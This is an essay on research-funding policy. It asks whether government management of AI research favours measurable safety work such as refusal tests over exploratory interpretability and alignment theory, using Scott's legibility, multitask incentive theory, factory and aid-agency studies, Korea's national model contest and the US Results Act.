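# Whether state research management favours measurable AI work over exploratory safety research

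## State research funding and AI safety research: the background

Governments fund much of the world's scientific research and manage it through budgets, targets and reviews. AI safety research aims to stop artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their developers did not intend. A government with its own AI programme would have to manage safety research while also building more powerful models, and safety research often gives officials much less to report. For a training run, the long computation that produces a model, officials can report the number of chips used, the cost in dollars and the model's test scores. A year of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs, may produce only a better research question than the original one.

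South Korea shows how much a model-building programme gives officials to report. In June 2025 its government launched a competition to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt to particular uses. The goal was at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, Nam (2026) reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. A vice-minister had plenty of figures to give when announcing the second-round results in August 2026. The three surviving teams would get the use of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models) worth about 120 billion won over six months, the Korean journalist 안 (2026) reported in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. The ministry had marked the teams out of 100: 40 points for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, 35 for experts' assessments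 and 25 for users'. A larger project is to follow in March 2027, Lee (2026) reported in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. The government plans to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and 800 billion won on training data for that project, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*.

Benchmark scores did not settle the Korean contest, though. The start-up Motif Technologies scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark from an independent testing company, while the three teams that went through scored 37, 35 and 31. The ministry said it eliminated Motif because its model did less well on usability. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reported that the company had objected and asked to see the detailed marks. So a programme with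 a numerical target still left 60 points in 100 to human judgement. However, all the teams had a working model to show the judges, and a group of interpretability researchers would often have nothing comparable.

### Legibility

The political scientist James C. Scott (1998), in *Seeing Like a State*, used the word legibility for the quality that lets officials at a distance identify, count and compare the things they govern. States create legibility by imposing standard names, measures and registers on local arrangements that make sense only to the people who live with them. The simplest example in Scott's essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), which revisits the book's argument, is a road between the Connecticut towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names work locally, but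 several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, and an ambulance dispatcher needs to know which one a caller means. The state's maps avoid the ambiguity by calling the road Route 77.

Scott's main example is the scientific forestry of late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials wanted to know how much revenue the crown's forests could yield each year. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They drove a nail into every tree, then counted the nails they had left to work out how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians calculated the volume of timber in a standard tree of each size, and a forester could use their tables to estimate the yield of a whole forest without visiting it. The tables left out the fodder, fruit, medicinal bark and grazing that local peasants depended on.

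Counting the timber had done little harm, but foresters then replanted the forests to match the tables, with a single species, all the same age, in straight rows. The first crop was a great commercial success. The second grew badly because the old mixed forest had built up the soil and the new one was depleting it. The damage took about a century to show clearly, and by then most forestry schools in Europe and the United States were teaching the German method.

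A research funder could do something similar to a scientific field. If it pays for results that it can count, researchers have reason to propose projects with countable results, and to train students who will do the same. The analogy with forestry is limited because scientists can and do argue with their funders, and an agency can hire people who understand the work. Such people resemble the "local tracker" in Scott's essay, the insider whom an outsider needs as a guide in unfamiliar country. Scott adds that the guide can manipulate an outsider who has no other way to navigate. Funders who rely on expert review, the judgement of research by qualified people, run the same risk, which is one legitimate reason for wanting numbers as well. The economist Brad DeLong made a broader case for legibility in a reply to Scott, arguing that a state cannot protect places that it cannot see.

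In research, legibility is how easily people outside a project can see, count and compare what it produces. Legibility bias is a tendency to fund or reward work more than its value warrants because its results are easy to check. A funder may also prefer a checkable result because it is worth more, which is not legibility bias.

Two well-known laws describe what happens when people manage by numbers. Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor.

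Many people know Goodhart's law in a stronger form, in which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The newsletter post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* traces that wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and argues that it cannot be right. Goodhart helped advise on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, so he was hardly opposed to targets as such. The Korean competition had a small dispute of the kind one would expect from Campbell's law, over "benchmaxing", the tuning of a model to published tests or known types of question. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The company found no evidence of systematic memorising or over-tuning, and the ministry let the marks stand.

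### From the legislature to the laboratory

A legislature usually gives public research money to an agency, such as a ministry or a research council. The agency divides the money among programmes and puts a programme manager in charge of each. The programme manager invites proposals from researchers and chooses which to fund, generally with advice from outside scientists.

Each level of the funding system has to account for its work to the level above. Researchers must give the programme manager a convincing plan and, later, a report on the results. At the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a large funder of basic research, final reports were once open-ended paper documents. *Are New Accountability Rules Bad for Science?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the NSF replaced them with a web form that has more detailed questions and feeds a central database. Programme managers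 must show the agency's leaders that the whole programme was worth its cost, and the NSF planned for visiting committees of experts to use the database to rate each programme. The agency must then submit a budget justification, the case for next year's money, to a finance ministry and the legislature. In the United States, the Results Act of 1993 requires it to include annual performance goals. Legislators answer to voters, few of whom ever read research reports.

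Readers at each successive stage tend to know less about the research and have more things to compare it with. A programme manager may have trained in the field and can follow a technical paper, while a finance official has to weigh the whole field against hospitals and roads. A benchmark score can be reported unchanged at every stage, but someone has to explain each time why a new research question is better than the old one.

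Pressure on a funding agency to meet targets need not reach individual researchers. Issues in Science and Technology notes that the Results Act leaves decisions about individual projects to the people with the most technical competence, and that US agencies planned to answer for whole portfolios of projects so that no single researcher had to meet every target. A portfolio can succeed even if many of its projects fail. Korea's competition has far fewer layers between the government and researchers, and offers less protection from failure. The ministry supplies GPUs to a handful of company-led teams, evaluates them after each stage and eliminates some of them.

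### Basic and mission-directed research

How tightly an agency manages a project depends partly on what kind of research the agency considers it. People do basic research to understand something, with no particular application fixed in advance. Mission-directed research serves the stated practical purpose of the agency that pays for it, such as defence, health or energy.

Basic and applied research overlap because "basic" describes the researcher's question and "applied" describes the funder's reason for paying. The US Department of Energy, for example, has a practical mission but also supports high-energy physics, one of the most basic fields of research. *Are New Accountability Rules Bad for Science?* notes that applied research questions are often very similar to those of basic science, yet most people in the field agree that managers cannot treat the two alike. Basic research needs more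 freedom in the details, while applied research has better-specified problems and identifiable customers, so a manager can draw up a road map and ask the customers whether they are satisfied. The Army Research Laboratory surveyed its customers with a simple mail-back form for each project.

Interpretability research does not fit neatly into these styles of management. A government would fund it for a practical purpose, to get AI systems that people can trust, so an agency might expect a road map with dated milestones. But the researchers are often still asking what kind of thing is happening inside the model, and they may not know enough to define intermediate milestones.

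### The range of AI safety research

Some safety research is easier to report because it has an agreed score. In this measurable safety work, researchers may run a refusal test, in which they give a model a fixed list of harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and count how many it refuses. They may also run a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would be harmful in the wrong hands. For example, they might give the model access to a practice computer network with known security flaws and count how many machines it breaks into. Both tests produce a number that an official can compare with the previous year's.

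Exploratory safety work is research whose questions or criteria for success are still unsettled. It includes much of interpretability, such as attempts to reverse-engineer a model by working out from its internal calculations what procedure it has learned. A team might trace how a model adds two numbers, from the digits in the question to the digits in the answer. Other researchers may reasonably disagree about whether the team's account of the procedure is complete or would hold for a harder task.

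Alignment theory, the attempt to work out in general terms how an AI system could reliably pursue the goals its designers intend, is further still from a score. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, offer a convenient specimen. They start from someone who cares about a goal *G* but can see only a measure *M*, and they ask how selecting for high *M* can go wrong. In the simplest case the measure is the goal plus random error:

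*M* = *G* + noise

Picking the cases with the highest *M* will select some that are truly good and some that were lucky, so the winners' true value will on average fall short of their scores. This happens even if nobody cheats and the measure is right on average. The paper also distinguishes three other ways to fail: the link between measure and goal may hold for ordinary values but not extreme ones, acting on the measure may itself break the link, or another party with different aims may exploit the measure.

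The paper's result is a classification, illustrated with simple models. It contains no experiment and has no benchmark to beat, so readers can judge it only by whether its distinctions prove useful. An expert could give an opinion on that, but a programme manager would struggle to turn the opinion into a figure for the annual report.

Work can become more or less measurable over time. If interpretability researchers agreed on a test of whether an explanation is correct, part of their field would become measurable. Whether work is exploratory therefore depends more on the current state of the question than on its subject.

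### Three claims

The suspicion that state management would be bad for AI safety combines three separate claims. In the first, capability research means work, including larger training runs, that makes AI systems able to do more.

1. State research management favours capability research over safety research.
2. Within safety research, state research management favours measurable work over exploratory work.
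3. State research management does both of these things more than company management does.

Claim 2 could be true even if claim 1 is false. Refusal tests are about as easy to report as training runs, so a state might fund safety research generously but support only the kinds that produce a score. Heavy state spending on capability would also not be enough to establish claim 1 as a case of legibility bias. The Korean government wants a model that can compete with the leading Chinese ones, and it would presumably want one regardless of how easy the results were to measure.

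Claim 3 needs separate evidence because Scott's theory gives it little support. *Seeing Like a State* names large commercial firms alongside state bureaucracies as the outstanding examples of institutions with this narrow view. In the later essay, Scott wrote that large-scale capitalism simplifies just as much as the state does, except that "for capitalists, simplification must pay". On that view, a company might be even less patient than a ministry with research that has no results to show.

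All three claims bear on the 2026 debate over who should control frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Proposals range from Senator Bernie Sanders's 50 percent public stake in the large AI companies to full nationalisation. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes Sanders's proposal, while the journalist Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls for full nationalisation. If the claims hold, a government that took over a laboratory for the sake of safety could end up with less exploratory work than the company had been doing. If claim 3 fails, a change of owner might make little difference to that work, and how the new owner chose and judged projects would matter more.

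## Why measured work displaces unmeasured work

A funder that rewards countable results can end up with less exploratory research even if it does not disapprove of that research or cut the budget for it. Displacement occurs when researchers put less effort into unmeasured work because measured work earns a larger reward.

The standard economic account of displacement is a model by Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and their workers respond strongly to bonuses. One of their examples is a dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach the basic skills tested, so they preferred a flat salary. Models with only one task per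 worker could not represent the opponents' argument.

### The multitask model

The model has a principal, who pays, and an agent, who does the work. In its simplest form the agent divides effort between two tasks, *t*₁ and *t*₂. The principal benefits from both but can measure only the first, and with some random error:

*x* = *t*₁ + error

The principal offers a wage made up of a fixed sum, β, and a reward of α for each unit of the measure:

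wage = α*x* + β

The agent then chooses the two effort levels, weighing the expected wage against the cost of the effort and the risk that bad luck in the measure will reduce their pay. The principal anticipates this when setting α. Since the wage only moves money between the two parties, the best α maximises the value of the work minus the agent's costs.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the tasks compete, so more effort on one makes further effort on the other harder. The second is that people enjoy working up to a point, so they will do some work without a bonus. An agent on a fixed wage therefore still works, and has no reason to refuse if the principal asks for a particular split between the tasks.

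Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to home renovation. A homeowner can easily check whether a contractor finishes on time, but cannot measure attention to detail or helpful advice. If the contractor finds an hour of any task equally burdensome, even a small bonus for punctuality gives them a reason to spend every hour on finishing on time and none on quality. If a careless job is worthless, the best contract is therefore a fixed price with no bonus, even when the contractor does not mind risk. Bonuses for finishing on time are common in commercial construction, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to commercial buyers' greater ability to specify and monitor quality.

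Some reward is often worthwhile when the tasks compete less directly. For an agent who does not mind risk, the best reward is

α = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the principal of a little more measured and unmeasured work. The fraction *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂, which comes from the agent's costs, is the amount of unmeasured work the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured work. To set the reward for measured work, the principal should therefore start with the value of that work and subtract the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The result can be negative, in which case the principal would gain by discouraging the measured task even though it is useful. If the agent dislikes risk, measurement error brings the best reward closer to zero.

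### A simplified illustration

An illustration with invented numbers shows how this could work in a laboratory. Suppose that the laboratory chooses its effort on measured work, *t*₁, and unmeasured work, *t*₂, to maximise

*b*·*t*₁ + *m*·*t*₂ − ½(*t*₁² + *t*₂²) − *k*·*t*₁·*t*₂

Here *b* is the reward for measured results and *m* is the researchers' own interest in the unmeasured work. The squared terms make each extra unit of effort cost more than the last, and *k* is how far the two tasks compete. At the best choice, a little more effort on either task would bring no further gain:

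*b* − *t*₁ − *k*·*t*₂ = 0

*m* − *t*₂ − *k*·*t*₁ = 0

The second equation gives *t*₂ = *m* − *k*·*t*₁. Putting that into the first and rearranging gives

*t*₁ = (*b* − *km*) / (1 − *k*²)

*t*₂ = (*m* − *kb*) / (1 − *k*²)

Let *m* = 1 and *k* = 0.5. The last two columns of the table show the work's total value to the funder, counting each unit of measured work as 1.

| Reward *b* | Measured work *t*₁ | Unmeasured work *t*₂ | Total value if a unit of unmeasured work is worth 1 | Total value if it is worth 3 |
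|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Doubling the reward from 1 to 2 triples the measured work and ends the unmeasured work. Whether the policy succeeds depends on the value of the lost work, but a funder who saw only the measured results would think it a great success. Each extra unit of measured work displaces *k* units of unmeasured work, here half a unit, so a stronger reward lowers the total value if unmeasured work is worth more than twice as much per unit as measured work. The table also leaves out the cost of the laboratory's effort, which is 0.5, 0.67 and 2 in the three rows. Subtracting this cost makes the strongest reward the worst of the three, even if both kinds of work are equally valuable.

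For the claim that state management favours capability, the measured task could be a training run and the unmeasured one safety research. For the claim about which kinds of safety research a state supports, the measured task could be refusal testing and the unmeasured one alignment theory. The principal could just as well be a company, so the model gives no special reason to expect worse results from a state.

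### When displacement is weak or absent

Sometimes the two tasks help each other, which makes *k* negative. With *k* = −0.5, raising the reward from 1 to 2 increases the unmeasured work from 2 to 2.67. *Job Design, Learning & Intrinsic Motivation* (Gibbs, 2021) gives the example of a professor whose research improves their teaching of a complex subject and whose conversations with students give them ideas for research. Something similar could happen in AI if interpretability researchers found out why a model kept failing a type of question and the training team used the finding to raise its score. A reward for the score would then support some interpretability research, but only the kind likely to raise scores.

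Strong professional norms also protect unmeasured work, up to a point. Researchers who care more about it have a higher *m*. With *m* = 2 instead of 1, the laboratory would start with more unmeasured work, and the reward would have to reach 4 before that work stopped altogether. But each increase in the reward up to that point would displace as much unmeasured work as when *m* = 1. This would not apply to researchers who simply ignored the reward.

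Relying on researchers' own interests also has a drawback. In Gibbs's model, employees value learning for its own sake, so they favour the tasks that teach them most, while the employer cares about output. Incentive pay shifts their effort from learning to output without destroying their interest in learning. That shift would be an improvement if researchers had been pursuing questions that fascinated them but mattered little for safety.

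Finally, rewards may be too weak to change anything. In the illustration, a reward of 0.5 or less does not change the amount of unmeasured work. Governments often announce stronger incentives than they deliver. Ghana and Zambia have both tried repeatedly since 1990 to tie civil servants' rewards to their performance, but Williams and Yecalo-Tecle (2019), in *Civil service reform and performance management in Ghana and Zambia since 1990*, found no case of a successful and lasting link in either country. A ministry's list of research targets is therefore weak evidence of displacement unless money, jobs or computing power depend on meeting them.

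### Evidence from factories

The most direct test took place in five factories in Fujian, China. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied 126 workers on simple jobs such as packing alarms and fitting parts into clocks. Managers counted each worker's output but checked no more than 5 percent of the products for defects, and they did not record who had made the ones they checked. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly examined every unit and recorded each worker's mistakes.

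A session typically lasted three days. After a baseline period, a randomly chosen half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit they made above an hourly target. The others received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard, and the groups then swapped. In one typical session, the bonus averaged about 40 percent of base pay. Across all sessions, workers produced 16.2 percent more per hour with the bonus than with the encouraging letter, and their defect rate was 72.4 percent higher.

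The effect depended heavily on how the factory normally paid its workers. Among those on a flat hourly wage, output rose by 29.0 percent and the defect rate by 97.0 percent. Among those already on piece rates, which pay by the unit, output rose by only 3.7 percent, and the change in defects was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that piece-rate workers were already producing close to their limit. Their theory also implies that these workers would have sacrificed some quality before the experiment. By the same reasoning, a new target might change little in a laboratory already judged by its scores, because most of the displacement would have happened earlier. The comparison is only suggestive, because the factories, not the researchers, decided who was on piece rates.

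Earlier studies found much weaker effects or none. Hossain and List ran an experiment in one of the same factories, using tasks where managers could see the quality of the work, and found that a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality. In Kenya and India, performance pay for teachers improved the results it rewarded without harming the other results that researchers measured. Hong and colleagues think many earlier studies missed displacement because workers knew someone was observing the unrewarded part of their work.

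When the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees to submit their reports on time, they became much faster. The quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not change, but their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter. The decline appeared where the referees' reputations were least at stake. A funder could apply this by having competent people look at unmeasured research and remember who did it, even if they don't score it.

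### Evidence from aid agencies and civil services

Research agencies, like aid agencies, pay for projects that head office cannot easily supervise. In *Navigation by Judgment* (Honig, 2014), the political scientist Dan Honig examined more than 14,000 projects from nine aid organisations to test whether agencies do better when they leave more decisions to field staff. *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig, 2018) analysed over 9,000 of these projects in 140 countries. Honig scored each agency's autonomy from surveys of donor practices, combining how secure its political support was with how readily it gave up control. He then compared the agency's six-point ratings of its own projects with the fragility of the country where each took place.

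Every agency did worse in less predictable countries, but the drop was much larger for agencies with little autonomy. The predicted gap between a project in a fairly stable country such as Armenia and one in a more fragile country such as Nigeria was over half a point for the least autonomous agency and about 0.06 points for the most autonomous. Honig's explanation is that agencies with insecure political support need numbers to show their legislatures, so they set targets that can prevent field staff from using their own judgement.

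Two projects to improve local government in South Africa illustrate the difference. The US agency USAID, which ranked 30th of 33 donors for autonomy, sent trainers to many municipalities and counted the people who attended their sessions, or "bums on seats", as one person involved put it. Britain's Department for International Development, which ranked second, placed advisers in municipalities for two or three years and let them set the goals they would report on. Honig judged the British project substantially more successful, though "by no means an overwhelming success".

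The study covers only nine agencies, which rated their own projects, and nobody assigned autonomy at random. The ratings can show how each agency's results changed as conditions became harder, but not which agency did best overall, because one agency's 4 may be another's 3. In *How Frequent Reporting of Quantitative Accountability Measures Can Undermine Bureaucratic Performance*, a Scholars Strategy Network summary of the research, Honig still recommends managing by numbers for well-defined tasks such as delivering vaccines, and reports that tighter control goes with better results in building roads.

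Studies of civil services suggest something similar. Rasul and Rogger's *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* compared a survey of management in Nigerian government organisations with independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects. Organisations that gave civil servants more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those with more incentives and monitoring completed fewer. The 2013 version put the fall at 14 percent and found that 38 percent of projects never started. *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, by Rasul, Rogger and Williams, found the same pattern in a study of 3,600 projects in Ghana.

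The Nigerian result is weaker evidence of displacement than it looks, because project completion is itself measurable work, and it was lower where incentives and monitoring were stronger. The 2013 paper attributes this to poorly targeted incentives for people with several tasks, and to the subjective judgement involved in evaluating staff. Replacing metrics with a superior's opinion may therefore create its own problems. The study is correlational, so managers may also have introduced more monitoring in organisations that were already failing.

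### Where research agencies fit

In *Bureaucracy* (2000, first published in 1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson offers a way to predict which agencies will have this trouble. He sorts agencies into four classes according to whether managers can observe their outputs (what staff do each day) and their outcomes (what changes in the world as a result).

| Class | Can managers observe outputs? | Can managers observe outcomes? | Example |
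|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Tax collection |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war |
| Coping | No | No | A school |

A state programme to train large models is close to a production agency because officials can see whether the chips are running and how the finished model scores. The programme's wider benefits to the country are harder to observe. Refusal testing looks more procedural because officials can count the tests but cannot easily tell how much harm the tests prevented.

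For a ministry, exploratory safety research is usually a coping task, because officials without technical training cannot tell a productive month from a wasted one, and the outcome they want may be the absence of an accident. Expert reviewers can see more of the outputs and judge whether an experiment was sound and its conclusion follows, so for them the work is closer to a procedural task. But they cannot observe the final outcome either, and a ministry that wants visible results may start counting papers and workshops.

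Private organisations have coping tasks too. In *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, Wilson (1993) recommends that government agencies whose goals are too vague to test should learn from private schools, colleges and hospitals, which have the same difficulty.

An agency's class also does not determine who makes its decisions. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez (2018), in *Autonomy and Authority in Public Research Organisations*, distinguish autonomous, heteronomous and managed organisations by how they divide authority between managers, who get it from the formal hierarchy, and researchers, who get it from the scientific community. A state laboratory where researchers have more authority than managers could leave most exploratory work to professional judgement, even though the ministry above it could not measure the results.

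### What does not carry over to research

The factory experiment was possible because inspectors knew what a defect was and could count every one. Nobody has a comparable list for exploratory safety research, so no one could run the same experiment on it, and a funder might never discover how much it had lost. The multitask model also assumes that the principal knows the value of the unmeasured work well enough to choose the best reward. But a ministry often does not know whether a line of alignment theory is worth three times as much as a benchmark result or nothing at all.

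The rewards also differ. A factory worker earned a bonus within hours and had no reason to expect the scheme to continue, while researchers work for years towards grants, jobs and the respect of their colleagues. This difference could weaken displacement, because a reputation for careful work is valuable, or strengthen it, because people can choose their whole training around what funders reward. The model also leaves out failures that teach something useful, which are central to the economist Gustavo Manso's model of exploration.

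Exploratory research is also partly measured. The economist Peter Klein, in *Field Experiment in Multitasking* (2013), remarks that university professors often neglect teaching because its quality is hard to demonstrate, and concentrate on publications and grants. Research is the measured task in that comparison. An interpretability team can publish papers too, and a funder that counted them would probably get more of them. Slow or inconclusive work that produces few papers would be most at risk.

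The aid studies concern field staff who know more than head office about changing local conditions. The comparison is reasonable because researchers also know more than their funders about a changing problem. But an unstable government and an unsettled scientific question are different sources of uncertainty, and Honig's figures cannot show how large the effect would be in a laboratory.

### Separate teams and ring-fenced budgets

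A laboratory can give training runs and exploratory research to different people, whereas a factory worker cannot leave the quality of a clock to somebody else while concentrating on quantity. If the laboratory's teams did not compete at all, *k* in the illustration would be zero, and the formulas would reduce to *t*₁ = *b* and *t*₂ = *m*. Unmeasured work would then stay at 1 whether the reward for measured work was 0.5, 2 or 20. This is the argument for separate teams and for ring-fenced budgets, which managers may spend on only one purpose.

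Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the same conclusion in a version of their model with two identical workers and many small tasks. The principal does best to give one worker all the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other all the easiest. The second worker can then have strong incentives without neglecting anything important, while the first has weaker incentives and a lighter load. An AI programme organised this way would pay its training team by results and give its exploratory team a steady budget. The paper's analysis of employment suggests hiring the exploratory researchers as salaried staff rather than contractors. It cites studies of electronics companies, in which difficulty measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a company would employ its own sales staff rather than use independent agents.

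Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks. In an AI laboratory, two teams with separate money may still need the same GPUs and advice from the same senior engineers. If the director can move either to the training team before a deadline, *k* is no longer zero. A ring-fence would therefore have to cover chips and staff time as well as money. The laboratory would also have to offer decent careers inside it, or ambitious researchers would leave for the team with the larger rewards. But if the separation goes so far that interpretability researchers rarely speak to the people training the models, the two kinds of work may stop benefiting each other.

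A ring-fenced budget for safety research as a whole would protect it from training runs but would not stop refusal tests from displacing alignment theory within it. Protecting exploratory work would require a second ring-fence within that budget, and someone would have to decide which projects qualified. Managers under pressure would have a reason to label ordinary testing as exploratory. The legislature would also have to keep renewing the protected budget with few results to judge it by.

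## How agencies justify research budgets to legislatures

US agencies have long asked Congress to fund research that may show few results for years. Since the late 1990s, the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, or Results Act, has required each agency to set goals with yearly targets, measure its progress and report to Congress. In theory, officials asked how a programme was doing would start to cite its results instead of the size of its budget. According to Issues in Science and Technology, many scientists assumed at first that Congress had not meant to include research, but the law allowed an exemption only for the Central Intelligence Agency.

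### Plans, targets and reports

Under the US Government Performance and Results Act, an agency first writes a strategic plan that sets its general aims for at least five years. Each year it also writes a performance plan to go with its budget request. This plan must give goals for every programme activity in an "objective, quantifiable, and measurable form". Six months after the end of the financial year, the agency reports whether it met them. The National Academies, private bodies that advise the US government on science, describe these requirements in their 2001 study *Implementing the Government Performance and Results Act for Research*.

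An office that handles public enquiries can promise to answer a certain share of telephone calls within three minutes, then count how many it answered in time. Research agencies could manage the strategic plan by keeping its aims very general. The NSF, for example, aimed to help the United States keep a leading position in every field of science.

Agencies found the performance plan harder to write. The first draft from the Agricultural Research Service, which runs the government's farming laboratories, relied heavily on publication counts. Senior managers rejected it, and staff replaced the counts with technical milestones due within two years, which covered only some of the service's work. NASA also used milestones, and aimed to produce 4 percent of the year's most important science stories as chosen by the magazine *Science News*. *Issues in Science and Technology* found that most goals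 in the first round of plans described outputs, such as running a facility for an agreed number of periods. Agencies mostly expressed goals for outcomes, such as preventing a disease, in words instead of numbers.

The yearly cycle was also too short for research. NSF staff told the National Academies that six or seven years could pass between a call for proposals and meaningful results. They also had to start on the 2002 performance plan before they had the 2000 report, so they could not use one year's results to correct the next year's goals.

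### Why basic research fits badly

The National Academies had already proposed a solution in *Evaluating Federal Research Programs* (1999). At the committee's workshops, some people thought agencies could measure the useful results of all research every year. Others thought this was impossible for basic research, and that agencies would end up submitting something meaningless, such as a list of their top 100 discoveries.

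The committee disagreed with both. It recommended judging applied research every year against milestones, as companies do. If the Department of Energy wanted cheaper solar power, for instance, it could track the cost of solar cells. The uses of basic research may take decades to appear. Research on atomic structure before the Second World War contributed to the Global Positioning System, but even a very favourable review of one year of that work would not have mentioned satellite navigation.

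For basic research, the committee recommended expert review of three things that people can judge while the work is under way:

- Quality is how good the research is compared with other work in the field. Specialists in that field judge it.
- Relevance is whether the research addresses subjects that matter to the agency's mission. Potential users and experts from related fields help to judge it.
- Leadership is whether the research is at the forefront of its field worldwide. An international panel judges it.

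All three usually change slowly, so an agency could carry out a full evaluation every few years and submit minor updates in between.

The committee also warned of a form of legibility bias, in which agencies might favour applied research because they could report practical results from it but only indirect signs of future benefit from basic research. This was a prediction, since agencies had barely begun to report under the Act.

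The 2001 study examined the five agencies that together paid for about 94 percent of federal basic research: the NSF, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Departments of Defense and Energy. At a workshop for the study, participants gave the National Academies an example of how a yearly target could work against good research. A researcher sets a measurable goal at the start of the year, then finds a more promising direction in July and changes course. The research benefits, but the researcher gets a low grade against the original goal. Similarly, an agency that ties all its money to stated goals at the start of the year has none left for a new direction.

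Interpretability research has a practical purpose but involves basic questions, so an agency could classify it as either applied or basic research. If the agency chose applied, it would have to give Congress milestones, whereas for basic research it could submit experts' judgements instead. The National Academies advised agencies to choose measures that suit the character of the research, so a government that followed this advice could justify exploratory safety work without inventing a score for it.

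### The descriptive alternative

If an agency cannot sensibly express a goal in numbers, the Act also lets it ask the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to approve an "alternative form". This is usually a pair of written descriptions, one of a minimally effective programme and one of a successful one.

NSF staff first drafted plans with standard counts of publications and of students trained. Senior managers thought the counts reflected little of what the NSF was trying to do, and they worried that researchers would start to favour quantity over quality. The agency therefore chose to describe acceptable and unacceptable performance in words. For example, a programme might count as successful if its grants had led to important discoveries, and as minimally effective if they had produced a steady flow of sound but unremarkable work.

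The NSF's visiting committees, which had previously checked only whether it awarded grants fairly, would decide which written description fitted its research. The agency kept numerical targets for its own management. The NIH followed the NSF in assessing research in words and administration in numbers, but its leaders thought that examples of breakthroughs were enough evidence. *Issues in Science and Technology* notes that analysts generally agree such success stories give managers no useful information, because they do not help anyone choose between programmes.

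The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), the NSF's largest investment at the time, shows why the agency wanted both kinds of goal. LIGO is a pair of detectors built to pick up gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time. By 2000 the NSF could report that the project had come in on time and under budget, but it could not know whether the detectors would ever find a wave. They first did so in 2015.

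Congress was not fully satisfied with the descriptive approach. The NSF combined about 10,000 new projects a year into a single research portfolio, and one workshop participant complained that the resulting documents did not even show that particular programmes existed. Legislators worried that the agency was asking them to accept scientific judgements without explaining how it reached them, and the visiting committees' reports were hard to get. Others at the workshop replied that Congress sometimes wanted the detail to steer money for political reasons. A representative of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, thought the Act was more flexible than agencies recognised. Some of the agencies having the most trouble had not made full use of the alternative form.

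### Later rules

Presidents and Congress have since changed the system several times. In 2002 George W. Bush's administration introduced the Program Assessment Rating Tool, a questionnaire that OMB used to grade programmes from "effective" to "ineffective". Half the score depended on results, and a programme without acceptable measures could receive the label "results not demonstrated". OMB had separate criteria for research (relevance, quality and performance), similar to those of the National Academies. The Obama administration dropped the tool.

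The GPRA Modernization Act of 2010 revised the original law. Agencies now write a new strategic plan for each presidential term and choose a few priority goals, which their leaders review every quarter. As of 2026, the amended law governs how federal agencies report on research, and it still allows descriptive goals with OMB's approval.

A separate executive order, Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking (August 2025), governs the approval of individual grants. It requires senior political appointees to review new calls for proposals and discretionary awards, and makes expert reviewers' recommendations advisory. It also calls for each award to include clear benchmarks for measuring success, which weakens the protection that projects had when agencies answered only for whole portfolios. By late 2026, Congress had not settled how much control the White House should have over science grants.

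### Whether the Act changed what agencies funded

Much of the early testimony suggests that the Act changed what agencies wrote more than what they funded. The Department of Defense told the National Academies that the Act had added no value to its evaluations, because it still used the same procedures. Many congressional staff had not found a way to connect performance results to funding decisions, partly because the results rarely matched the structure of the budget.

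Some legislators resisted budgets organised by results. When the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration based its 1995 request on the goals in its strategic plan, the Senate Appropriations Committee sent it back and asked for the traditional categories. The agency then prepared its budget in both forms. Around 2000, the Department of Energy was trying to build performance goals into its budget when appropriators, the legislators who decide how much each agency gets, told it to remove the high-level goals. They wanted a performance measure for each budget line, down to items of $2 million or $3 million. The department's Office of Science was already using more than 150 measures, a number its own representatives called unwieldy.

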